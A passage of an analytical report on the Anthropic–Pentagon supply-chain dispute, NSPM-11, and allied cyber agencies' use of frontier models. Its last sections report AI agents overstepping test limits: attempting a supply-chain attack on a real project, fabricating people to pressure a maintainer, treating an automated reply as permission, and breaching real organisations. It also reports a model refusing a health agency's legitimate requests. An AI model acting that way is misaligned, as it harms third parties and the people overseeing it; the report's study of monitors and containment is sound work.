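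Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges reached opposite results partly because of this difference in wording.

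Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had justified the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be using "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Two days later, he sent Amodei new contract language with the comment, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

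Anthropic challenged both designations on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered Anthropic's challenge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

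In August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied section 3252, which covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

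On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating it, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could stop dealing with Anthropic entirely without reviewing Claude's use in each system.

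The two rulings are compatible on the wording of the laws, but they conflict on free speech. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas points out that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy by Anthropic and acted only when negotiations failed. Lin relied on Hegseth's attacks on the company's "arrogance" and on Michael's complaints about its behaviour in the press. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal to agree set off the dispute. But the failed negotiation does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. That order was at issue in Lin's case but not in the D.C. Circuit case.

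Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the D.C. Circuit, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the same list. She argued that under a broader reading, the government could use the law against any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words point to different threats.

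Henderson's reading seems better, partly because the majority's is so broad. The National Law Review warns that the majority's reading could apply to any company that can update its software or cut off a customer for not paying. It could also apply to most of the safeguards on restricted cyber models. OpenAI trains GPT-6 Astra to refuse certain requests, just as Anthropic trains Claude. A secretary of war would still have to find that the refusals endangered national security, but would not have to show that the maker meant harm.

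The majority also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push software updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the evidence in the California case. A Claude model on a Pentagon system doesn't change on its own, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before use. The majority's concern makes more sense for future models, because tests might miss something Anthropic had trained into one.

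### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

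Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request was public by early December, so the FASCSA designation was still in force.

### How agencies kept using Anthropic's models

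The FASCSA designation covers the Pentagon's systems and the work contractors do for it, and Lin had blocked the president's wider ban. As a civilian agency, CISA could therefore use Mythos without breaking either rule.

The Pentagon had given itself 180 days to remove Claude and used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after negotiations collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The phase-out period explains that use, but not why the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, adopted a new Anthropic model in April.

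In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", which the whole government was handling together because the model was so good at finding and patching flaws. He gave a policy reason but didn't identify a legal exemption. One possible basis for an exemption is that FASCSA governs purchases, and Anthropic told the California court that it had supported work on critical software at no cost to national security customers. However, the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "from all DoW systems and networks", whether or not anyone had paid for them.

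On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities." That answer does not rule out use for cyber defence. He also complained that Anthropic's terms prohibited weapons development, but RedState reports that the company allowed it, and Lin found that Anthropic had insisted on only two restrictions. Michael may have been describing older terms.

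The NSA's use of Mythos on sensitive networks supports Lin's conclusion that officials did not really fear sabotage. An agency can reasonably distrust a supplier for one job and use it for another, but it would be odd to rely on a suspected saboteur to find flaws, because a sabotaged model could overlook exactly those that an enemy wanted to keep open. This use fits better with the D.C. Circuit's view that the dispute was about contract terms.

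### What NSPM-11 requires

Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, before either court had made its main ruling. The memorandum, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with national security systems. It doesn't name Anthropic, but several clauses deal with the issues in the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

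| Clause | Operative words | What it means for restricted or modified models |
|---|---|---|
| 2(a) | "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals without delay" | Agencies should seek the newest models, but makers have no duty to supply them |
| 2(b) | "commercially or internally customized AI technologies" | Agencies may use altered versions where a commercial product doesn't suit their security or mission needs |
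| 2(c) | "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" | Agencies must make sure that suppliers can't do this to systems that missions depend on |
| 3(b) | "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" | Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct conflicts with the policies in section 2, as far as the law permits |
| 4(a) | "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors" | Agencies had until 3 October to update their purchasing procedures |
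| 4(b) | "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" | Officials had until 3 September to plan for these, subject to funding |
| 5(f) | "conformity verification and sustainment of high-security AI systems" | The Pentagon, through the NSA, and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard test methods |

The memorandum contains no rule on whether classifiers must stay on or how much refusal training a model may have. Clause 2(b) lets an agency use a version with fewer safeguards, but the agency must still get that version from the maker, or obtain the weights and permission to alter them.

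Clause 2(c) also requires AI to be "steerable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. An official could cite this to demand a model that refuses less. But the clause's limits on suppliers seem to cover what a company could do to a system already in use, so they wouldn't obviously prohibit refusals the maker trained into a model before delivery.

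Clause 2(c) covers only "material" changes, a term the memorandum doesn't define, so a minor repair may not need approval. The clause also covers what a company is able to do, whether or not it ever does it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can always switch it off. Agencies may use "contractual clauses or other means" to comply, but a contract that forbids a shutdown doesn't make one impossible. An agency that took the wording literally would therefore have to run the model in an environment the government controls.

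The rule on several suppliers is the least controversial, and a second supplier would have helped the NSA when it lost access to Mythos 5. But each additional model needs testing, and the tests required by clauses 2(c) and 5(f) make it harder to meet clause 2(a)'s requirement for access "without delay".

Clause 3(b) could affect Anthropic directly, because it covers subcontracts and the Pentagon has used Claude through other companies' platforms. Agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes such as testing, threat intelligence or mission-critical work, and must report them to two White House advisers. A waiver could give continued use of Mythos a clearer basis than Michael's explanation, but it would not lift the FASCSA designation.

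Ending a contract is also milder than labelling a company a security risk, and Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to end contracts. But the memorandum doesn't define a "pattern of conduct", so a supplier can't tell whether the term covers insisting on the same usage limit in three negotiations, or a classifier that keeps interrupting an agency's work.

### The case for government control

A commander needs a tool to work in an operation the way it worked in training. If a company retrained a hosted model to refuse more requests without telling anyone, network defenders might discover the change in the middle of an attack. Military decisions also belong to government officials because they answer to voters and courts, and AI company executives do not.

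As an example, Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If he described the offer accurately, his fear of a veto was reasonable, because a call could delay the response to an attack.

Many cyber defenders have found that well-meant safeguards can also block legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of the agency's requests. Nobody showed that Anthropic had acted in bad faith, and the company worked to fix the problem.

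Testing doesn't remove this risk completely. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Tests can show how a model responds to the requests testers thought of, but not how it will respond to every request in a real operation.

These arguments support a ban on hidden changes and remote shutdowns, but they are weaker against a written limit that the Pentagon can read before signing. If officials don't like the limit, they can buy another model, as the Pentagon eventually did.

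### The case for the maker

A model's developer has usually tested it more than any customer has, and sees failures across all its customers. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposed limits were based on how Claude behaves, including its "edge cases" and "failure modes". A general who would ground an aircraft on its manufacturer's warning has reason to take such advice seriously too.

The maker may also need to act quickly, for instance to filter out comments planted in code to mislead a model that scans it. NSPM-11 makes no exception for emergencies, so if the filter counts as a material change, an agency that depends on the model for its missions might have to keep using the vulnerable version until an official approves the fix.

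The rule would change little on isolated networks, since Anthropic already can't alter a copy of Claude deployed there. It would matter more where a company still runs the model or its filters, as OpenAI says it does under its Pentagon agreement.

The memorandum neither mentions nor rules out approving urgent fixes in advance. A contract could give advance approval only to fixes that stop outsiders from hijacking the model, provided the maker notifies the agency and can restore the old version. Any change that makes the model refuse more of the agency's own requests would still need separate approval before it took effect. Some fixes will do both, and the contract would have to specify who decides in those cases.

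### Surveillance that the law already allows

The civil-liberties objection is that "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does. Clause 2(d) of NSPM-11 forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that may be lawful. For example, an agency could buy location records from a data broker and have a model combine them with public posts and court records to profile everyone in a city. Each step might be legal, partly because no agency used to have enough staff to do this to a whole population.

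NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting civil liberties. It gives citizens no new right to sue, and it calls for a classified annex that the public can't check. It also orders the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, which shows how easily the government can rewrite a limit that exists only as policy.

The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation joined briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The dispute also involves free speech. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage debate among the people who best understand how the technology might cause a catastrophe.

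Anthropic's contract gave weak protection against mass surveillance, because the company couldn't see whether the Pentagon was obeying it. A company can also drop such a limit whenever it likes, and an agency can switch to a supplier that never had one. Congress could set a limit that binds every agency, whichever model it uses, and courts could enforce it. Until Congress does, a company's refusal to sell a model for mass surveillance is worth having. The government has a much better case for changing suppliers over such a refusal than for punishing the company.

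## NATO and European cyber agencies

European cyber agencies depend on the same American models as US agencies, though their governments had no part in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Some have published more about their results than their US counterparts. The Polish and EU agencies have found flaws in named products, with published fixes, whereas only unnamed sources have described what CISA found with Mythos.

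### The review of 27 software projects

In November 2026 ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, and CERT-EU, the team that handles attacks on EU institutions, published a joint report on a review of 27 software projects. They used several frontier models, including some of OpenAI's, and tools such as the security plug-in for Codex. According to OpenAI, the developers who maintain the projects confirmed 95% of the 88 potential issues they assessed as genuine.

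Maintainers are good judges because they know the code and have little reason to admit to a flaw that isn't there. The low number of false alarms also helps maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, because disproving a bad report can take hours.

The 95% covers only the issues that maintainers assessed. If the agencies had sent 200 reports and received answers on 88, the true share of genuine issues could be anywhere from 42%, if all the unanswered reports were wrong, to 98%, if they were all right. OpenAI's summary doesn't show how many reports were sent or whether agency staff removed weak findings first. If they did, the 95% would measure the staff's judgement as well as the models' performance.

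The figure also excludes flaws that the models missed. A model that found one obvious flaw in each project and missed 50 others would score 100%. To estimate how many flaws the models missed, the agencies would have to plant known flaws in the code or compare the results with a thorough human audit.

A genuine issue may also be trivial. OpenAI's summary omits a breakdown by severity, the number of fixes, the staff hours and how the agencies chose the projects. Previously unaudited code would probably contain more easily found issues than the Linux kernel. The result also combines several companies' models, so it is weak evidence for any one model.

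ENISA also used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the developers have fixed all four. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* describes the worst of them, which has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. It was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program didn't check whether an account recovery link had already been used, so an attacker who got hold of an old link could potentially reset the password and take over the account.

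Automated tests that feed a program random data and wait for a crash would probably miss this mistake, because it doesn't cause one. To notice it, a reviewer has to understand that a recovery link should work only once. Language models can review a lot of code this way, though a careful human could also have found this flaw.

### Six flaws in RouterOS

The clearest case of a restricted model helping defenders comes from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team. In September 2026 it disclosed six flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on routers from the Latvian company MikroTik (CERT Polska, 2026).

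| Flaw | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| CVE-2026-67279 | Skip the login over SSH, a protocol for remote control, and create or overwrite files |
| CVE-2026-86060 | Get full administrator rights with a specially written username |
| CVE-2026-67276 | Log in as a user whose public key they know, without the matching private key |
| CVE-2026-67277 | Read fragments of the router's memory or make it restart |
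| CVE-2026-67278 | Impersonate a secure server that the router connects to |
| CVE-2026-67281 | Read protected files, including stored passwords, through the web interface |

An attacker who combined the first two flaws could take over a router without a password if its SSH service was reachable from the internet. Both affected versions as far back as 6.0.

CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI agent to look for flaws in RouterOS. The researchers chose which parts of the system to examine, built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, and wrote an explanation of the system and rules for testing it safely. The agent then set up and restored the machines, compared software versions, read technical standards, compiled code, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected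 flaws.

The agent did particularly well when it treated each protocol as a series of stages and checked what happened if a client skipped, repeated or reordered them. In the SSH flaw at the top of the table, for example, if a client asked for new encryption keys before logging in, RouterOS continued as though the client had already logged in.

The researchers checked every suspected flaw on a real RouterOS system, repeated the test on a clean machine and ran control tests to rule out other explanations. They reported that the most laborious parts were preparing background material, designing the laboratory, choosing what to investigate and verifying the results, which included weeding out false conclusions. The models "significantly accelerated" the analysis, but the advisory gives no figure for the time saved. The need to weed out false conclusions is a reason not to treat ENISA's 95% figure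 as the accuracy of a model's raw output.

### How much the RouterOS findings helped

Attackers were already using the two flaws together. eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* dates the first known successful attacks to 2 September, one day before MikroTik released its fixes. CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped the attacks it had seen.

The advisory doesn't explain how the attackers learned of the flaws. If the attackers found the flaws independently, CERT Polska's work gave router owners a fix about a day after the first known attack, rather than perhaps weeks later. If details leaked while CERT Polska and MikroTik were preparing the fixes, the benefit is much less clear. Attackers often work out a flaw by comparing a program before and after its fix, but these attacks began before the main release.

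The findings, which Polish users made with an American model, also helped defenders outside Poland, including in the United States. On 10 September, CISA added two of the six flaws to its list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack, and it added a third on 25 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026).

MikroTik's first fix for one flaw, CVE-2026-67278, was incomplete, and the company had to issue another after Robert Żegleń reported the problem. To get owners to update, it sent a phone notification to everyone with its app, which it had never done before.

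Slow patching limits the benefit of finding flaws faster. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports ENISA's finding that 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems.

Most flaws found with AI are also less urgent than those in RouterOS. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck thought AI was so far helping people find flaws more than exploit them. The 1% figure is a good reason not to measure a defender's success by the number of flaws found. The other discoveries can still be useful, since some may have escaped attack because developers fixed them in time.

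### NATO's 300 billion tokens

NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs the alliance's networks, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models through Daybreak. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, counting both input and output.

The two-million-line logistics program in the earlier example came to 20 million tokens, so 300 billion tokens would be enough to read it 15,000 times. The same total could come from reading 15,000 different programs of that size or from an agent rereading one program. A high total can even be a sign of waste, because an agent that keeps repeating its work uses more tokens than one that finds the flaw at once. "Up to" also means that 300 billion was the total for the busiest month, not the average.

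Token counts are more useful for estimating costs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's standard prices, 300 billion tokens would cost $2.4 million if they were all input and $12 million if they were all output. NATO may have used cheaper models or negotiated a discount.

In Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, Dylan Browne, who heads the NATO agency, says that NATO will study its token use to control costs and compare competing products. Yeni Şafak reported that Browne also called the models a "generational leap" in cyber security, but his remarks appeared in OpenAI's own announcement, which doesn't give the number of flaws found or attacks stopped at NATO. Those numbers, along with the staff time saved, would be much better evidence of a benefit than his praise.

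NATO members are also practising with AI agents. At the 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, participants built, deployed and evaluated agents for cyber operations. The technical environment included Daybreak. OpenAI says the training emphasised human oversight but doesn't describe how the agents performed.

### Which versions the allies have

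CERT Polska is the only one of these users known to have a model with altered weights, the retrained GPT-5.5-Cyber. It used this model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which was sensible because GPT-5.6 Sol refuses nearly all advanced requests. The advisory doesn't identify which model found each flaw.

| User | Models named in public | Modified version? |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska | GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes for GPT-5.5-Cyber; settings for GPT-5.6 Sol not stated |
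| ENISA | Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra | Not stated |
| NATO | None, only "advanced cybersecurity models" | Not stated |
| British agencies | Mythos Preview | Not stated |

The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Anthropic nor the European Commission has said which configuration ENISA received. If Anthropic left the cyber classifiers on, ENISA's tests would reveal more about the classifiers than about the model.

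The models probably run on computers that the companies control. Vetted Daybreak users normally reach OpenAI's models through ChatGPT, Codex or the API, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention a copy of them on NATO's own networks. CERT Polska did use an isolated laboratory, but to hold the routers under test rather than a model's weights.

OpenAI's announcement also lists the French and German cyber agencies as users, along with the Ukrainian Ministry of Digital Transformation, which uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure from persistent attacks. The announcement gives no results for any of them.

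### The British route

British agencies gained access to Mythos in April, the month Anthropic announced it. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that the NSA's UK counterparts have said they have access through the AI Security Institute. These counterparts are presumably GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and its National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks.

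Access "through" the institute could mean that it lends the agencies its accounts, runs scans for them or just shares its test results. Only the first two would let the agencies search their own code for flaws. The institute's permission to evaluate a model may not cover daily use by network defenders, and Axios doesn't describe the terms. The institute often tests models with safeguards off, but the agencies may have had a more restricted version.

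Even so, Britain benefited from having a body that already worked with the companies. The institute's staff could test Mythos as soon as Anthropic supplied it, while the European Commission was still negotiating. Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States may also have helped. The EU now seems to want something similar, as ENISA and CERT-EU are building a test platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

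### Five months of negotiation

ENISA didn't get Mythos until September. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings in the spring without agreement, and that Commission officials then flew to San Francisco to make their case. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

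Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access, so the report that month that the agency already had it was premature. The US export order then barred foreigners from using Mythos 5, but only for about two weeks, which explains a small part of the delay. None of the parties has given a reason, but contract terms, security checks or a shortage of computing capacity may account for the rest.

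ENISA also took months to get access to OpenAI's models, according to Clubic. It has had access since July, and was testing GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. The first agreement seems to be the slow part, so agencies would benefit from negotiating terms that cover future models instead of starting again with each release.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators some leverage. Its rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission said it would seek access if necessary. However, the power to examine a model for risks doesn't give ENISA the right to use the model to defend networks, so the agency would still need the company's agreement.

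### What allies could lose

The most obvious risk is losing access overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June. If a similar order had covered OpenAI's models in August, CERT Polska might have lost access to them halfway through the RouterOS work.

Vincent Strubel, who heads ANSSI, the French cyber security agency, told Clubic that SecNumCloud, France's security qualification for cloud services, helps protect against a "kill switch", where a foreign cloud provider shuts down a service. But it doesn't guarantee access to a technology if a government blocks its export.

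Losing access to AI models will do more damage as agencies come to rely on them for live defence, because an attack needs an immediate response, while an interrupted code scan can be resumed a week later. ENISA and CERT-EU have used advanced models since July to monitor EU institutions continuously. The Commission's IT department is also planning automatic responses to some high-risk attacks, such as those that spread outside working hours, according to a document obtained by Politico and reported in ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026). The plan includes human supervision.

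Allies can also reveal their weaknesses to their supplier. If a scan finds a flaw in NATO software, an American company may keep a record of it. The NSA may use the same models to look for flaws in products that Europeans rely on, and it has no duty to tell them what it finds.

These risks don't justify giving up American models. The United States also has reasons to keep supplying its allies, since a break-in at NATO could expose American secrets. But the Commerce Department's order cut off even the NSA, so shared interests offer allies little protection against a hasty decision.

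### European and open models

The European Commission's July action plan on cyber security and AI, in the text published by the Council of the EU, acknowledges that frontier capabilities are mainly developed outside the EU. The Commission urges organisations to start with the AI they can already get, including open-source models.

ENISA is testing how well models from the French company Mistral find, fix and exploit flaws, but has not published results. Mistral recently raised €3 billion, the largest funding round for a European technology company. The money improves its chances of competing but doesn't show that its models are good at cyber defence.

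EU agencies are also evaluating Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, according to *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Once an agency has downloaded a model's weights, no foreign government can switch the model off. The agency still has to control who uses the model and test it for sabotage, such as training that makes it overlook certain security flaws.

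Open models also lag behind the best American ones, though ENISA (2026) estimated in July that they may reach a similar level in nine to 12 months. That delay may be tolerable for routine scanning, because CERT Polska found the RouterOS flaws with models that were no longer OpenAI's strongest by the time it published.

In October, someone used a publicly available AI tool to attack the European Commission, forcing it to take several applications offline. Politico reported that the tool was ARTEX, a program for finding weaknesses in computer systems (cited in Help Net Security, *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems*, 2026). ARTEX's original repository disappeared after reports of misuse, but copies remain available. The Commission found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole, and wouldn't say whether it uses AI to defend itself.

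European agencies would probably do best to use American models from more than one company while they can, and to keep an open model ready on their own computers. To find out how much they would lose if they had to rely on the open model in an emergency, they could give it old versions of the 27 projects and count how many of the 84 confirmed issues it finds. The test would work only with a model trained before anyone published those issues, since a newer one might reproduce them from its training data.

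## Tests with safeguards switched off and failures of isolation

CERT Polska's researchers kept their agent in an isolated laboratory and gave it rules for testing safely. Several other testers in 2026 had weaker isolation than they thought or deliberately allowed internet access, and their agents targeted real people and organisations. Most of these agents ran without cyber classifiers, as a government red team's model might.

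### The July tests at the AI Security Institute

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs, including 43 with Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. In each run, an agent worked alone on a security challenge over many steps. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the companies' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

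In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that the real target relies on. It tried to add the code to a public open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence that the actions caused harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

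That comes to nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These rates are unreliable because the runs affected each other. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's run also reused something another company's agent had left behind.

The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not what they could use the internet for. OpenAI said the two sides had different expectations of how such tests would run, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the rules. But agents misbehaved even in some runs where they had everything they needed.

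Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real targets, but not fully why they attacked them. The other five models attacked no real targets in 44 runs under the same conditions, though some may have been less capable.

### The September simulation

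The institute then built a simulation to study this behaviour without endangering anyone. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which an agent faces a hard security challenge and seems to have been given internet access by accident. Other language models, mainly Claude Opus 5, simulated the network, the websites and the software maintainers. Most scenarios began with a summary of the agent's earlier attempts, all of which had failed. The instructions listed the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns each time.

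They tested a version of GPT-6 Astra from before its public release and compared it with two older OpenAI models. The table shows how often each model reached the last stage of a supply-chain attack, delivering malicious code to a project outside the test. The exact percentages come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Model | Scenarios | Runs that reached the last stage |
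|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | A smaller selection | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Main set | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Main set | 29.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | The ten that most often led it to attack in early tests | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same ten, with a clearer statement of scope | 4 of 49 (8%) |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra faced the same kind of scenarios without classifiers, so the gap between 6.3% and 29.2% reflects a difference between the models. Neither figure shows how often this behaviour would occur in everyday work, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke it. However, some runs ended while the agent was still stuck at an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced more attacks.

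The clearer statement of scope, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," cut complete attacks from 52% to 8% in the ten worst scenarios. Any agency can easily add such a sentence, but 8% is still far too high for an AI agent working near important systems.

In those ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the software sent a standard reply telling Astra to use its best judgement. Astra treated the reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. An agency that leaves agents unattended could change the standard reply to a refusal or make the agents stop until a person answers.

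The main doubt about the study is whether Astra would have behaved the same way with real targets. It often remarked on signs that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Either way, it broke the rules of the test, and a red team can't accept that from a tool it uses on a live network.

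OpenAI had assessed the same model more favourably. In Astra's system card, it described the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, with about half as many serious problems in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. It also found Astra much less likely to take unauthorised or destructive actions in tests of web browsing and office work.

Both findings could be right, because a model may behave well on routine tasks and badly on a security challenge that it keeps failing. OpenAI's results matter more for an agency that uses Astra to review code, and the institute's matter more for one that uses it to break into a well-defended network.

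### The missing comparison

Both studies tested the models only with classifiers off, so they don't show the effect of removing the classifiers. The models still had their refusal training. According to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*, this training sometimes held Mythos 5 back in July.

Souly and colleagues think OpenAI's safeguards would probably have blocked much of what Astra did. Anthropic's tests support this view, since Fable 5's classifiers flagged nearly every attempt on ExploitBench. But a classifier that strict would probably also have interrupted the authorised part of the July test, because attacking a simulated network looks much like attacking a real one.

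A government red team has the same problem. It needs the classifiers off to do its job, but this removes whatever protection they gave against an agent acting on systems outside its targets. A monitor that checks each action against a list of permitted targets would suit it better. OpenAI's monitor for Astra is a step towards this. The institute could measure how much each safeguard helps by repeating its scenarios with the classifiers on, and then with only such a monitor.

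### Agents that reached real organisations

In the July tests, the agents reached the internet because the institute allowed it. Scientific American noted that they did not break out of the institute's sandboxes. OpenAI had a more serious failure the same month, when agents broke out of one of its internal security evaluations and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI concluded that companies need to improve the security of the environments where they develop and test models as the models become more capable.

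The break-in led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, and it found that its models had breached three organisations in incidents going back to April, according to The Hacker News (2026). The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed research model. Anthropic had not known about the breaches before the review.

By September Anthropic had counted four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which Anthropic says is standard for such tests. A much larger search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, found no other incidents as serious.

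OpenAI had a similar case at Irregular, a company that tests its models. There, too, an error had left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet, and the target's invented name happened to belong to a real website. The model attacked that site and used login details it found. According to OpenAI, Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way.

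These false assurances probably made the models less careful. A model that has been told it can't reach the outside world has little reason to check whether a website is real. Testers should therefore confirm for themselves that the isolation works before each run, and also tell the model what to do if it finds a connection that shouldn't be there.

The testers were also slow to notice. The AI Security Institute's agents were active from 25 July until its general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July. Staff then contained the incident within about an hour. OpenAI took about a week to notice its agents' attack, according to sources cited in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). Anthropic did not notice its earliest incident for about three months. These organisations are among those that know the models best, so an agency can't assume its own staff would be quicker.

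### Retraining and emergent misalignment

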